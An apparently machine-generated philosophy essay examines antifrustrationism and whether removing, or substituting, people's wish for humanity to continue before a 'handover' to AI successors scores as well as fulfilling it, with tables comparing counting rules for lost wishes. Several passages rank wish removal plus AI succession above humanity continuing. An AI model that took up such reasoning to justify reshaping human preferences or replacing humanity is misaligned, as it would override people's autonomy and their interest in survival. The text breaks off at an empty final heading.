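# Removing rather than fulfilling people's wish for humanity to continue before a handover to AI

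## What does antifrustrationism say about people's wishes?

Antifrustrationism is the view in moral philosophy that unfulfilled wishes make a world worse, while fulfilled wishes make it no better than if nobody had ever had them. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige named the view and argued for it in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998).

Antifrustrationism becomes uncomfortable when applied to wishes about humanity's future. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Suppose AI systems will one day take humanity's place. If not having a wish is as good as having one that comes true, then getting people to stop wanting humanity to continue might seem as good as letting it continue. No philosopher appears to have recommended this, and whether it follows from the view depends on exactly what antifrustrationists claim about wishes and what they leave open.

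### What it takes for a wish to come true

A preference, also called a "wish" or "desire" here, is an attitude in favour of something being the case. It is fulfilled if that thing is the case, and frustrated if it is not.

Whether a wish is fulfilled or frustrated depends on the facts, not on how the person feels. If a woman wants her brother to have survived a shipwreck and he is alive on an island, her wish is fulfilled even though she is mourning him. If he drowned, her wish is frustrated even if she is cheerful because she believes he is alive. Wishes about times after one's own death work the same way. Someone who wants there to be human beings in the year 3000 will never find out whether there are, but the wish will still be fulfilled or frustrated. Fehige also holds that people can have a preference without being aware of it, because their preferences depend on the attitude they would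 take to a thing if they had it fully in mind. So a person who has never thought about human extinction may still have a preference against it.

Many philosophers think that a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants, but they disagree about which wants count. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) lists some of the options. A theory might count people's actual desires or those they would have in some idealised situation, and it might count only present desires or past and future ones as well. Some versions count only desires about the person's own life, which would exclude most of the wish for humanity to continue, because that wish is largely about other people's lives.

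Fehige assumes that how good a world is depends solely on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. Under this assumption, the wish for humanity to continue counts towards how good a world is. Someone who thinks that pleasure or knowledge matters whatever people want will reject the assumption and need not accept the conclusions Fehige draws from it.

### Fehige's thesis

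The thesis itself is short. Other things equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good. In words that Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes from the paper, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." (The Center is a research group concerned with preventing suffering on a very large scale.)

Add the ordinary premise that it is better for a preference to be fulfilled than frustrated, and a full ranking follows. Fulfilled and absent are level, and frustrated is below both. To compare wishes of different urgency, give each one a strength s. The value v of a single wish is then:

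- v = 0 if nobody has the wish
- v = 0 if someone has it and it is fulfilled
- v = −s if someone has it and it is frustrated

The value of a life or a world is the sum of these numbers. Antifrustrationism itself only compares having one preference with having none, while everything else stays fixed. Giving preferences strengths and adding up the numbers goes beyond that, but it is the simplest way to extend the thesis to cases with many people.

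Antifrustrationism contrasts with the total preference view, on which fulfilled preferences add value, frustrated ones subtract it, and the sum determines overall value. Dietz takes a formulation of this kind from Chris Heathwood, whom he calls the leading contemporary defender of desire-based theories. On this formulation, one life is better for a person than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfaction over frustration.

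| A wish of strength s | Antifrustrationism | Total preference view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fulfilled | 0 | +s |
| absent | 0 | 0 |
| frustrated | −s | −s |

The two views disagree only in the first row, but they can give the same life very different scores. Say Ana wants, with strength 6, to live near her sister, and does. She also wants, with strength 2, to play the cello well, and doesn't. Her life scores +4 on the total view and −2 on antifrustrationism. Suppose she comes to want, with strength 10, something she already has. Her score rises to +14 on the total view but stays at −2 on antifrustrationism. If instead she learns to play the cello well, her score rises to +8 on the total view and to 0 on antifrustrationism, which is the highest score any life can get on that view.

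The qualification "other things equal" matters because a new wish usually affects other wishes. Someone who takes up running may sleep better, as she always wanted to, or may neglect her children, who want her attention. Antifrustrationists count all of these effects. They deny only that having the new wish and fulfilling it is, in itself, better than never having it.

### Why a fulfilled wish might add nothing

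Fehige argues partly from an example. Somebody paints the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House red. Kate then takes a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red, so her wish is fulfilled as soon as she has it. Most readers will say that nobody has done her a favour, but on the total preference view she is better off than before, by however much she now cares about the tree.

Derek Parfit had earlier described a case that Dietz calls the main example in the literature. Someone injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. Over forty years, she satisfies about 14,600 strong desires, and on the total view each one adds to her well-being. Parfit found it implausible that the injection benefits her at all. Under antifrustrationism it doesn't, because the satisfied desires score 0 in total,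 and the first morning she couldn't get the drug would add a large negative number.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer expressed a similar thought in the *New York Review of Books* in 1980, using the image of a moral ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. Fulfilling a wish can therefore be urgent even though it never leaves things better than if the wish had not existed. Similarly, repaying a loan is worth doing, but it would be odd to take out loans for the gain of repaying them. The image shows that the view is consistent, but it is a weak argument for the view, since anyone who thinks fulfilled wishes add value will say that the ledger should also have a credit column.

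Dietz also reports a more general line of support. Philosophers often say that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit desires. Someone who changed the facts to make her beliefs true would have misunderstood what beliefs are for. Getting fulfilled desires by coming to want whatever is already the case looks like the reverse mistake, a kind of cheating. Antifrustrationists accept only half of this idea. They give no credit for creating a wish that the world already meets, but they give full credit for removing a wish because the world will frustrate it, which is also a way of changing desires to suit the world.

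Antifrustrationism does well on two cases that Dietz raises as a problem for anyone who denies that new satisfied desires are a benefit. In both, a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Dietz finds it hard to deny that owning the book would be good for her once she has the wish, or that a bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming, and can't prevent it, would benefit her by ordering a copy in advance. The view's value function implies both verdicts. With the hypnosis and no book, she scores −s. With the hypnosis and the book, she scores 0, whenever the book was ordered, so the book helps her. Without the hypnosis she would also have scored 0, so the hypnosis and the book together do her no good. Explaining all of this at once is harder than it looks, and doing so counts in the view's favour.

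### The friend who takes up a hobby

The main reply is also an example, which Dietz takes from Heathwood. Introducing a friend to a new pastime or dish that she comes to love seems to benefit her. She might have had no wish to play the cello before you took her to a lesson, but now have a strong one that is fulfilled most evenings. If new fulfilled wishes count for nothing, it is hard to see how you have benefited her.

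An antifrustrationist can answer that the cello serves many wishes she already had, such as wanting company and not wanting to be bored on winter evenings. Introducing her to the instrument spared her some frustration, which counts in the scoring. Most real friends probably do have such wishes. The answer is less convincing for a friend who was already perfectly content, because many people will still see the introduction as a kindness.

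The examples on both sides change more than one thing at once, so it would be a mistake to rely much on any of them. Kate and Parfit's addict each get a new fulfilled wish, but the wish comes from a pill or a needle, and what they want is pointless. Perhaps readers are reacting to the tampering. Dietz quotes Connie Rosati's point that when people come to care about something through hypnosis or religious indoctrination, it may be alien to them, because someone has made them fit it. If that is what went wrong with Kate, her case is evidence about pills more than about the value of fulfilled wishes, and it should make us just as wary of a pill that takes a wish away. The cellist gets a new fulfilled wish without any tampering, but she also gets a lot of enjoyment. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is what makes a life go well, can explain why her case differs from the addict's without mentioning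 wishes.

Dietz gives two further reasons for thinking that new fulfilled wishes are good for people. The first is that nearly everyone agrees it harms a person to give her a new wish that will be frustrated. This gives some reason to think that a new fulfilled wish benefits her, and antifrustrationists need to explain why the two cases differ. Singer's ledger describes the asymmetry without explaining it. The second reason is that the life of someone who cares about almost nothing seems to lack something important, yet the value function gives a perfect score to a person with no wishes at all. This objection seems harder to answer than the cellist example, because antifrustrationists usually respond by pointing to a person's older wishes, and this person by stipulation has none.

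Published opinion leans towards the critics. The Center on Long-Term Risk page, which is marked as outdated, lists eight critical discussions and describes those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug as the most interesting. It lists one favourable treatment, by Dagfinn Karlsen, and includes an invitation to write a defence. Dietz names Toby Handfield as another defender of a version of the view, but Dietz himself argues that every general theory that denies the benefit of new satisfied desires has a significant drawback.

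### A perfect life and no life at all

Antifrustrationism implies that a life in which every wish comes true is no better than never having existed, because 0 is the highest possible score. This troubles people more than the examples do. Nearly every actual life includes some frustrated wish, so it is worse than never having existed. A world of ten billion people, each satisfied except for one small frustrated wish, is worse than a world with nobody in it. These conclusions follow directly from the value function, so an antifrustrationist who wants to avoid them has to give up the thesis or change how the scores are added up.

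Comparing a life with no life at all is different from comparing it with the same life ended early, so the first comparison does not show that killing people is good. Most living people want to stay alive and have projects and attachments that death would cut off. Killing them frustrates those wishes, so it scores badly under antifrustrationism. People also matter to one another, and a person whose own life scores below 0 may prevent far more frustration than she suffers.

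Still, on this view death is bad for someone only so far as it frustrates wishes she has. Dietz brings up people who don't strongly want anything for themselves in the years ahead. His examples are a newborn baby, a teenager without a care in the world and someone in despair over a lost love. Each might have had decades of good life ahead, forming new wishes and seeing them fulfilled. Antifrustrationism implies that those later fulfilled wishes have no value and that missing out on them is no loss, though it is natural to think that these people would lose a great deal by dying.

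Applied to the species instead of one person, the same reasoning implies that the end of humanity can be bad only because it frustrates people's wishes, above all the wish for humanity to continue. The good lives that future people would have had do not make it a loss.

### From ranking outcomes to choosing what to do

Antifrustrationism is a view about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone may do. Suppose a dying man wants to see the sea once more. His nurse can drive him to the coast, or she can secretly put a drug in his tea that makes him stop caring about it. Under antifrustrationism, the two outcomes are equally good, other things equal. Someone can consistently accept that ranking and still hold that the nurse must not drug him without his consent, because people have rights over their own minds or because she has a duty to be honest.

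Anyone who wants to conclude that it would be right, or even permissible, to take away people's wish for humanity to continue needs a rule of action in addition to antifrustrationism's ranking. Negative preference utilitarianism is such a rule. It holds that people ought to minimise frustrated preferences, and that rights and duties of honesty matter only so far as respecting them reduces frustration. If two acts lead to equally little frustration, either is permissible, and if slipping the drug into the tea leads to slightly less, the nurse ought to do it. Antifrustrationism and negative preference utilitarianism go well together and are easy to confuse, but Fehige argues for antifrustrationism as a thesis about value in the opening section of his paper, and only afterwards begins to translate it into moral principles.

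### The handover

Here, "the handover" means the date from which AI systems succeed humanity. After that date people have no more children, but nobody is killed. Everyone alive at the time lives out their life, and the AI systems carry on alone once the last human has died. Some philosophers have defended succession by AI, including Derek Shiller in 2017. Defending it doesn't require antifrustrationism, because someone who thinks the successors' lives would be better than ours can favour a handover on the total preference view.

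For an antifrustrationist, fulfilled preferences score 0 however many there are, so the successors' good fortune is no argument for a handover. Frustrated preferences would be an argument against it, and a population of AI systems with many of them could easily outweigh everything on the human side. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will have preferences at all, let alone whether the world will match them. To consider human wishes separately, we assume throughout that the successors have no frustrated preferences, either because all their preferences are fulfilled or because they have none. Both cases score 0, which leaves only people's frustration to count. This assumption is not a forecast, and anyone making an actual decision about a handover would have to defend it.

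## How does the argument for removing the wish run?

The argument combines antifrustrationism's ranking with a claim about what happens to a wish when someone loses it. Removal here means causing someone to stop having a preference without fulfilling it. In steps:

1. Other things equal, only frustrated wishes affect how good an outcome is, and they make it worse.
2. Once someone has lost a wish, nothing that happens later can frustrate it.
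3. So if people lose their wish for humanity to continue and a handover follows, that wish counts for 0.
4. If humanity continues and people keep the wish, it is fulfilled and also counts for 0.
5. So, other things equal, removal followed by a handover is as good as granting the wish.

Step 1 combines Fehige's thesis with the ordinary premise that frustration is bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk page quotes Fehige as writing that what matters about preferences is "that they don't have a frustrated existence." A wish can avoid this by being fulfilled or by ceasing to exist, and the quoted sentence gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

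Step 2 sounds like common sense. A dentist who wanted to be an astronaut at eight and stopped wanting it at twelve hasn't been let down. But some theories count past desires, so the step is open to dispute.

Satisfying people by changing what they want is a familiar idea. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, notes that preference utilitarians usually think about changing the facts to fit people's preferences, but could also change the preferences to fit the facts. She argues that changing the preferences sometimes seems morally right. A plausible case is that of friends who kindly help a widower stop wishing for his wife to come back. But nobody can grant the widower's wish, whereas people could grant the wish for humanity to continue. Most of us would think this difference important, but antifrustrationism gives it no weight in itself.

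Philosophers have mostly discussed choices about life and death rather than the removal of a wish from living people. Such choices dominate the symposium in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998) on actions that affect which preferences will exist, because someone who never lives never has a preference. The removal argument involves both kinds of action, since living people lose a wish and the handover that follows prevents a new generation from having wishes at all.

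### A hundred people and four options

Imagine a world of a hundred people who each wish with strength 10 that humanity continue. Their other wishes turn out the same whatever happens, so we can leave them out. There are four options.

- Option A: humanity continues. The hundred people get their wish, but the next generation has unmet wishes of the ordinary sort, about work, love and health, with strengths adding up to 500. That could be another hundred people with 5 each.
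- Option B: the handover takes place and the hundred people still have their wish. It is frustrated, at a cost of 100 × 10 = 1,000.
- Option C: somebody removes the wish, and then the handover takes place.
- Option D: somebody replaces the wish with a wish for AI systems to succeed humanity, and then the handover takes place and fulfils it. This is substitution.

| Option | The hundred people's wish | The next generation's wishes | Total |
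| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Humanity continues | 0 (fulfilled) | −500 | −500 |
| B. Handover, wish intact | −1,000 (frustrated) | 0 | −1,000 |
| C. Removal, then handover | 0 (absent) | 0 | 0 |
| D. Substitution, then handover | 0 (replaced by a fulfilled wish) | 0 | 0 |

The numbers support a stronger conclusion than step 5. C and A are equally good with respect to the hundred people's wish, but C scores 500 higher overall because it has no next generation to have unmet wishes. Any continuing human population will have some unmet wishes, so if nothing else is counted, antifrustrationism ranks removal and handover above the continuation of humanity.

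The size of the figure doesn't affect this ranking. C would still be ahead if the next generation's unmet wishes came to 5 instead of 500. Improving human life can bring A closer to 0 but never above it. Someone who also accepts negative preference utilitarianism and thinks the table includes everything relevant would have to conclude that people are obliged to choose C or D, not just permitted to.

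The table also favours A by including only one further generation. If each later generation also has unmet wishes of 500, A's score equals B's after two generations and is lower after three. Later generations may also want humanity to continue, but while it does, that wish is fulfilled and scores 0, so it doesn't raise A's score. Over a long enough future, then, antifrustrationism favours a handover even if everyone alive objects to it and nobody changes their mind, although removing the wish first makes the handover better still.

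Michael St. Jules, who defends a view close to Fehige's, discusses a similar choice within a single life. Someone can either have one interest that is partly unsatisfied, or have it fully satisfied but acquire a second interest that is partly unsatisfied. Antifrustrationism sometimes favours the first option. St. Jules doesn't regard this as overriding the original interest, because it avoids a second interest that would have gone unmet. This is unlikely to reassure the hundred people in B, who lose what they want in order to prevent disappointment for people who will never exist.

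### Removal compared with substitution

C and D have the same score however strong the new wish in D is, but D is riskier. Suppose the new wish has strength 10 and there is a 10% chance that the AI systems fail and humanity has no successor. Then D has an expected frustration of 100, while C still has none, because people in C have no wish either way. An antifrustrationist should therefore prefer C, unless the new wish has some other benefit, such as keeping people from becoming listless.

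The closest published case to option D is in *The Desire Machine*, a paper about the theory that people are well off when their desires are satisfied. Its hypothetical machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes you desire everything that actually happens. You then approve of the world as it is, lose any motivation to change it, and become lethargic. The paper objects that the theory implies you should enter the machine, even though doing so clearly wouldn't be good for you.

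The argument leads to the machine gradually. If you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, woodworking seems the sensible choice, because you are more likely to get what you want. But if desires that are easier to satisfy are better, then desires that the world already satisfies are best, and those are the only desires the machine supplies.

An antifrustrationist would agree that woodworking is the safer choice, but would consider acquiring neither desire at least as good. Because the machine also removes frustrated desires, she still has to count using it as an improvement, other things equal. Option D is like using the machine on a single wish. That would leave most of people's motivation intact, so the lethargy is a weaker objection to D than to the machine. It is harder to say how much of the remaining unease about the machine also applies to D.

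### What "other things equal" leaves out

C is ahead of A by 500, or 5 for each of the hundred people. If C has further costs of more than that, and A doesn't, A comes out ahead. The example leaves out several things that could make the difference:

- Wishes people already hold. In the table, a wish that someone has held for forty years and then lost counts the same as a wish that nobody ever had. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that many people who see no value in creating and satisfying new interests still think that thwarting existing ones makes things worse.
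- Wishes about wishes. People may want to go on caring about humanity's future, or may not want anyone else to decide what they care about.
- Connected wishes. Someone who wants humanity to continue may also want grandchildren, or want people to go on speaking her language. Removing the one wish leaves the others in place, and the handover frustrates them.
- People who are not changed. Each person whom the removal misses adds 10 to the cost of C. If it misses fifty of them, C falls level with A.
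- Limits on how people may be treated, like those that may forbid the nurse to drug the dying man's tea.

An antifrustrationist can count most of these as frustration and put them in the table. She can't count limits on how people may be treated, because they don't affect how outcomes rank. It is less clear whether she can count a wish that somebody used to hold.

In practice, nobody could remove a wish this important from a whole population without changing anything else. That makes it risky to apply the table to a real decision, but it doesn't refute the argument. If people's wish for humanity to continue had few connections to anything else, and they didn't mind losing it, the harms the table omits would be small and C would still rank above A. Someone who finds that ranking wrong even then must reject one of the argument's steps.

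### Deriving the ranking from three outcomes

Critics can say that step 1 simply places zero at the top of the scale, so that nothing could ever count in favour of a fulfilled wish. St. Jules tries to derive the ranking from more basic judgements, starting with the claim that a wish gives us a reason to fulfil it but no reason to create it. He compares wishes with promises. If you have made a promise, you have a reason to keep it. The fact that you could keep a promise is no reason to make one, but the fact that you would break it is a reason not to.

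Looking back from an outcome, we can ask whether choosing it was a mistake with respect to one particular wish. If someone in that outcome has the wish, and another available outcome would have fulfilled it better, the choice was irrational, all else equal. If no one in that outcome has the wish, it gives no ground for complaint, however well another outcome would have fulfilled it.

St. Jules applies this test to three outcomes that differ only in one wish:

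- Full: someone has the wish and it is completely fulfilled.
- Partial: someone has the same wish and it is less than completely fulfilled.
- Absent: nobody has the wish.

When all three options are available, choosing Partial is a mistake, because Full would have fulfilled the wish better. Choosing Full or Absent is not a mistake. St. Jules then assumes that permissible options are always better than impermissible ones, which makes Absent better than Partial. He also assumes that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available (the independence of irrelevant alternatives), so Absent is better than Partial even when Full is unavailable. Full and Absent tie for best, and Partial ranks below both, as antifrustrationism requires.

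A critic can object at the start that the wish does give a ground for complaint against Absent. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes a similar reply to an argument about creating people. If the suffering someone would experience in a world is a reason against bringing that world about, then her flourishing in a world can equally be a reason for it. Likewise, the fulfilled wish in Full could be a reason to prefer Full to Absent. St. Jules replies that this would let wishes justify their own existence. But people who think you do a contented friend a favour by introducing her to the cello already believe that new fulfilled wishes can be worth having. They will see nothing wrong with that, so the derivation gives them little reason to change their minds.

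I think independence is the more vulnerable assumption. Suppose that only Partial and Absent are available. Looking back from Partial, people would find no available outcome that would have fulfilled the wish better, so they made no mistake under the test. Under the test, people make a mistake when they fail to fulfil a wish that they could have fulfilled. The argument needs independence to get from this to the claim that an unfulfilled wish is worse than no wish even when nobody could have fulfilled it.

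*Modal Ethics* (2018) makes a similar point about people's lives. If we bring people into existence, we mustn't leave them worse off when we could have made them better off without unduly burdening anyone else. Someone can accept this without thinking it would be better for those people never to exist.

However, a critic who rejects independence needs something besides the test to explain why it would be bad to create a person whose every wish is bound to be frustrated. Nearly everyone thinks it would be bad, but creating that person passes the test because no available outcome would have fulfilled those wishes better.

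The derivation also has a gap. Full and Absent both pass the test, but it doesn't follow that they are equally good. Becoming a poet and becoming a philosopher may both be choices that aren't mistakes, yet the two careers may be too different to be exactly equal in value. If the same is true of Full and Absent, a small advantage on one side may not settle which is better overall, so the next generation's unmet wishes would no longer guarantee that C is better than A.

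Without independence, the test rules out B, because the hundred people have a wish that A would have fulfilled. It permits A, since none of the four options includes a next generation whose wishes are better fulfilled. So the conclusion that C is better than A no longer follows. If the hundred people's wish counts as absent in C, the test permits C too, so removing the wish is still as permissible as granting it.

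That condition is doubtful. St. Jules defines an outcome as an entire history, including the past, and a wish is absent from an outcome only if nobody in that history ever holds it. In option C, a hundred people hold the wish until somebody takes it away, so the wish is not absent from that outcome.

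## Is removing a wish the same as its never having existed?

Option C scored 0 for the hundred people's wish because step 2 of the argument counts a lost wish the same as one that nobody ever had. Antifrustrationism doesn't settle whether that is right, because Fehige compares a satisfied preference only with "the non-existence of this preference", and a lost wish fits neither description.

One phrase in the volume that contains his paper points against step 2. The abstract for the symposium in Fehige and Wessels mentions actions that affect the frustration or satisfaction of preferences that "exist (have existed, or will exist)". An action today can affect whether a past preference is frustrated only if events after the preference has gone still count. But the phrase is a parenthesis in an abstract signed by seven people, who may have been thinking of the wishes of people who have died rather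 than wishes that living people have lost.

### Three ways to count a lost wish

Suppose that each of the hundred people would, if left alone, want humanity to continue throughout 40 adult years, and that the handover comes in year 35. Humanity's end is certain from then on, so we can say that the wish fails in that year. Each wish has strength 10, as before. There are at least three ways to score a wish that somebody removes before year 35:

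- The endpoint count: a wish is frustrated only if its holder still has it when it fails. If she has already lost it, it scores 0.
- The yearly count: every year in which she holds a wish that is failing, or that will fail later, counts in proportion. Spreading a strength of 10 over 40 years gives 0.25 a year for each person, or 25 a year for all hundred.
- The permanent count: if she ever held the wish, its failure counts in full, even if she lost it long before.

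| Option | Endpoint count | Yearly count | Permanent count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Humanity continues | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| B. Handover, wish intact | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| C. Removal after 10 years, then handover | 0 | −250 | −1,000 |
| C. Removal after 30 years, then handover | 0 | −750 | −1,000 |

Only the endpoint count supports the claim that removing the wish is as good as granting it. On the other two counts, the hundred people's wish scores 0 if humanity continues and less than 0 if they lose the wish before a handover.

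The stronger claim, that C is better than A overall, holds on the yearly count if the wish is removed before year 20, when the loss reaches 500. Anyone planning a removal would then have a reason to act early, because the loss is only 25 after one year and zero if people are raised without the wish. On the permanent count, C scores the same as B, so removing the wish achieves nothing.

If there are three further generations instead of one, A falls below C even on the permanent count. So counting lost wishes in full can show that removal is pointless without showing that humanity should continue.

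The same rule must apply to everyone else's lost wishes. The next generation in A will outgrow plenty of wishes that never came true. Suppose these have a total strength of 5 for each of its hundred members, on top of the 5 already in the table. The permanent count then lowers A's total by 500, to −1,000, the same as C's. If people held those wishes for a quarter of their adult lives, the yearly count lowers A's total by 125. (People alive now have outgrown wishes too, but these are the same in every option and cancel out.) A critic who adopts the permanent count to make C look worse may therefore find that A looks just as bad.

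### The case for ignoring lost wishes

The best reason for ignoring lost wishes is that people outgrow so many. A boy might want to live in a lighthouse from the age of five until he is twelve. At forty, happily settled in town, he inherits one, but he has no desire to live in it and sells it. If lost wishes counted in full, the sale would make his life worse in one respect. And since children can want things very badly, his old wish might be stronger than his present liking for town, in which case he ought to have moved. That seems absurd. He has no reason to give the old wish any weight, let alone more weight than what he wants now.

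According to Heathwood's desire-based theory of well-being in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), a desire is satisfied only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it. If someone wants fame today but no longer cares about it when he becomes famous tomorrow, his desire for fame is not satisfied.

This overlap requirement, which Heathwood calls "concurrence", helps him answer an objection about advertising. Suppose a late-night commercial makes a man want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. It seems doubtful that getting one would do him any good. Heathwood replies that the man probably won't want it by the time it arrives, in which case the theory doesn't count it as a benefit. If he is still glad to have it, Heathwood thinks it does benefit him, however he came to want it. The requirement also means that the benefit depends on how strongly and for how long someone wants the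 thing while he has it, so years of wanting it beforehand add nothing.

The requirement fits with another choice Heathwood makes. Citing Krister Bykvist (1998) among others, he distinguishes theories on which the satisfaction of a desire is good for a person from theories on which the desired thing itself is good for her, and he adopts the first kind. Satisfaction consists of wanting something and getting it, so it makes sense to require both at the same time.

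Heathwood's cases are about getting things one no longer wants, and step 2 is about not getting them, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If moving into the lighthouse would do nothing for the baker, it is hard to see how not moving in makes him worse off. However, Heathwood is asking what makes a life go well for the person living it, and Fehige is asking how good a world is. Someone could agree that the baker is no worse off and still think that a world is worse when people's hopes are never fulfilled.

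Dietz argues that antifrustrationists treat frustration as some hedonists treat pain, as an objective evil that is bad for people whether or not they care about avoiding it. Removing a wish then seems like taking a painkiller, which doesn't undo the pain someone has already had. If a wish is already frustrated during the years before it is removed, those years should be included, as they are in the yearly count. The endpoint count is correct only if frustration doesn't begin until the wish fails.

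### When does a wish about the future fail?

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, gives an example in which he wants chocolate cake on his next birthday and will get it, but will no longer want it by then. On the version of the desire theory he uses, his desire is satisfied now, because it is already true that he will have the cake. The value of this satisfaction is the intensity of the desire multiplied by how long it lasts. Skow adds that some people may prefer a theory on which this doesn't make him better off, and notes that Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in 1984.

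Suppose the bakery has lost the order, so there will be no cake. On Skow's version, as in the yearly count, the person's desire is frustrated for as long as he has it, even if he stops wanting cake before his birthday. On Heathwood's version, he loses nothing if he has stopped wanting cake by then. Both theories require an overlap, but Skow's requires the desire to exist while a statement about the future is true, and Heathwood's requires it to exist when the person gets the thing.

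If an antifrustrationist defends step 2 with Heathwood's kind of overlap, a wish can be frustrated only while somebody holds it and its object is failing to occur. Someone who now wishes for there to be human beings in the year 3000 won't be alive then, so no handover could frustrate that wish. B would then have no downside and there would be no need to remove anybody's wish, which is more than the antifrustrationist wants to show.

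Treating the wish as failing in year 35 doesn't help much. In B, the hundred people go on holding it until year 40, five years after it fails. If frustration is proportional to the length of that overlap, the total for B is five-fortieths of 1,000, or 125. That is less than the 500 for A, even though everyone in B still objects to the handover.

Most antifrustrationists would presumably say that B frustrates people's wishes. They then have to allow that an event can frustrate a wish that people hold long before it happens, which makes it difficult to explain why the years before a removal should count for nothing. They could insist that only a wish its holder never gives up can be frustrated, but they would need a reason for this that doesn't come from overlap. For wishes about the distant future, the yearly count seems to fit antifrustrationism better than the endpoint count.

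The yearly count has problems of its own. It makes the score for someone's fifth year depend on what happens in her thirty-fifth. This is not so strange, because later events often settle whether earlier hopes were in vain, without changing what those earlier years were like. A more serious problem is the weight it gives to duration. If two people equally want humanity to continue, but one has wanted it for forty years and the other for one, the yearly count makes the first person's frustration forty times as bad as the second's. Some difference seems reasonable, but many people would doubt that it should be this large.

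### The case for counting lost wishes

Two features of the lighthouse case may explain our reaction to it. The boy's wish was about his own life, and he gave it up by growing up. The following case has neither feature. A botanist spends thirty years protecting the last colony of an orchid on a hillside. The landowner slips her a drug that ends her interest in plants, and a month later he ploughs up the hillside. On the endpoint count, he hasn't frustrated her wish for the orchid to survive, but most people would say that he has, and that drugging her first made things worse.

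A defender of the endpoint count can reply that we are reacting to the drugging, which may be a terrible way to end a wish but still ends it. To avoid this reply, suppose that a stroke ends the botanist's interest instead. A flood then threatens the orchids, and a friend who knows how much they meant to her drives out and saves them. Some readers will say that he hasn't done anything for her, since she is now indifferent. Others will think that he has, because he saved what she spent thirty years working for. The case against step 2 is less decisive here than in the story with the drug, but some of it remains, and there is no wrongdoing to explain it.

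The principle behind Dietz's hypnosis case is that once someone has acquired a desire for something, that thing benefits her. This seems to support the friend, because as Dietz words it, the principle applies to the botanist even after her stroke. But it would also apply to the baker and his lighthouse, and the hypnotised woman still wants the book when she gets it. The principle is therefore weak evidence of what Dietz thinks about lost wishes.

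If we counted only the wishes people hold when a decision is made, planners could make their plan acceptable just by carrying out its first half, the removal of the wish. A decision in year 30 to remove the wish and then hold the handover would have to take account of the wish, whereas the baker could ignore his childhood. But Dietz objects that theories that count only present and past desires make the value of a life depend on when we assess it, even if nothing in the life changes. The same objection applies here, because the handover would be bad for the hundred people when assessed before the removal but not when assessed afterwards.

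Even the permanent count gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the planners reconsider after the removal in C has taken place in year 30, but before the handover. If they go ahead, the removed wish counts as a loss of 1,000. If they cancel, that wish is fulfilled and the only loss is the next generation's 500, so they should cancel. But in option D, people have acquired a wish of strength 10 for AI systems to succeed humanity. Cancelling would frustrate this new wish, a loss of 1,000, and add the next generation's 500, for a total of 1,500. Going ahead would mean a loss of only 1,000, for the old wish. Under the permanent count, the planners should therefore not substitute the new wish for the old one, since the loss in A would be only 500, but once they have done so, they should go ahead with the handover.

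### Is the wish for humanity to continue conditional on keeping it?

Some wishes can be lost without harm on any way of counting. On Monday, a man books a table at a curry house for Friday. By Friday he would rather have soup, so he cancels. Cancelling doesn't frustrate Monday's wish, because he wanted curry on Friday only if he still felt like it. His wish was conditional on its own persistence. Losing such a wish scores 0 even on the permanent count, because its condition no longer holds.

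If people's wish for humanity to continue is conditional in this way, step 2 is true of that wish, whatever we think about lost wishes in general. If the wish is unconditional, whether step 2 is true depends on which count is right.

One way to find out is to ask people whether they want humanity to continue even if they later stop caring about it. A woman might be asked, for example, to suppose that an illness will leave her indifferent to humanity's future at seventy. Most parents would want their children to be well even if they themselves stopped caring about them, and many people's wish for humanity seems more like this than like wanting curry. Curry is no fun to eat without an appetite, so it makes sense for people to want it only if they will still want it when they eat. But people who want humanity to go on for thousands of years don't expect to be there to enjoy it. They care about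 other people's lives, which will go just as well whether or not they themselves lost interest at seventy.

The opposite answer is plausible for some people. A novelist might want humanity to continue mainly so that her books will have readers in two hundred years. If she stopped caring about being read, she might not mind what happened to humanity, and she might say so now. Her wish is at least close to being conditional.

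The test may also give the wrong answer for everyone else. If the dentist had been asked at eight whether he wanted to become an astronaut even if he grew up not to want it, he might well have said yes. The test would then count his wish as unconditional, yet it no longer seems to matter. People answer such questions while they still have the wish, so a yes may show only how strong the wish is. If a wish can be unconditional and still not matter once it has gone, showing that people's wish for humanity to continue is unconditional won't be enough to refute step 2.

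A critic of step 2 can answer that a grown man's change of mind cancels a childhood wish about his own career because he has authority over his career. He has no such authority over what happens to other people, including whether the species survives, so changing his mind can't cancel a wish about that. This would explain why the lighthouse and the orchid seem different. But antifrustrationism, as Fehige states it, doesn't distinguish wishes about oneself from wishes about others, so this would be an addition to the view. It would also have awkward consequences. If a man campaigned in his twenties for his country to become a monarchy and now wants it to remain a republic, his earlier wish would still count against the republic.

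In a real population, some people would hold the wish conditionally and others unconditionally. If sixty of the hundred people hold it unconditionally, C scores −600 on the permanent count, just below A, and −450 on the yearly count with removal after 30 years, just above A. C falls below A on the permanent count if more than fifty people hold the wish unconditionally, and on the yearly count if at least sixty-seven do.

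The case of the monarchist suggests that many people attach a different condition to their wishes. A thoughtful person might want humanity to continue unless she comes to see a good reason why it should not, which is different from wanting it only for as long as she has the wish. If a sound argument persuades her to give up the wish, her condition is met, and a later handover frustrates nothing. If a pill or a stroke ends the wish, she has seen no such reason, and the handover still frustrates it on the yearly and permanent counts.

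## What if people do not want their wishes changed?

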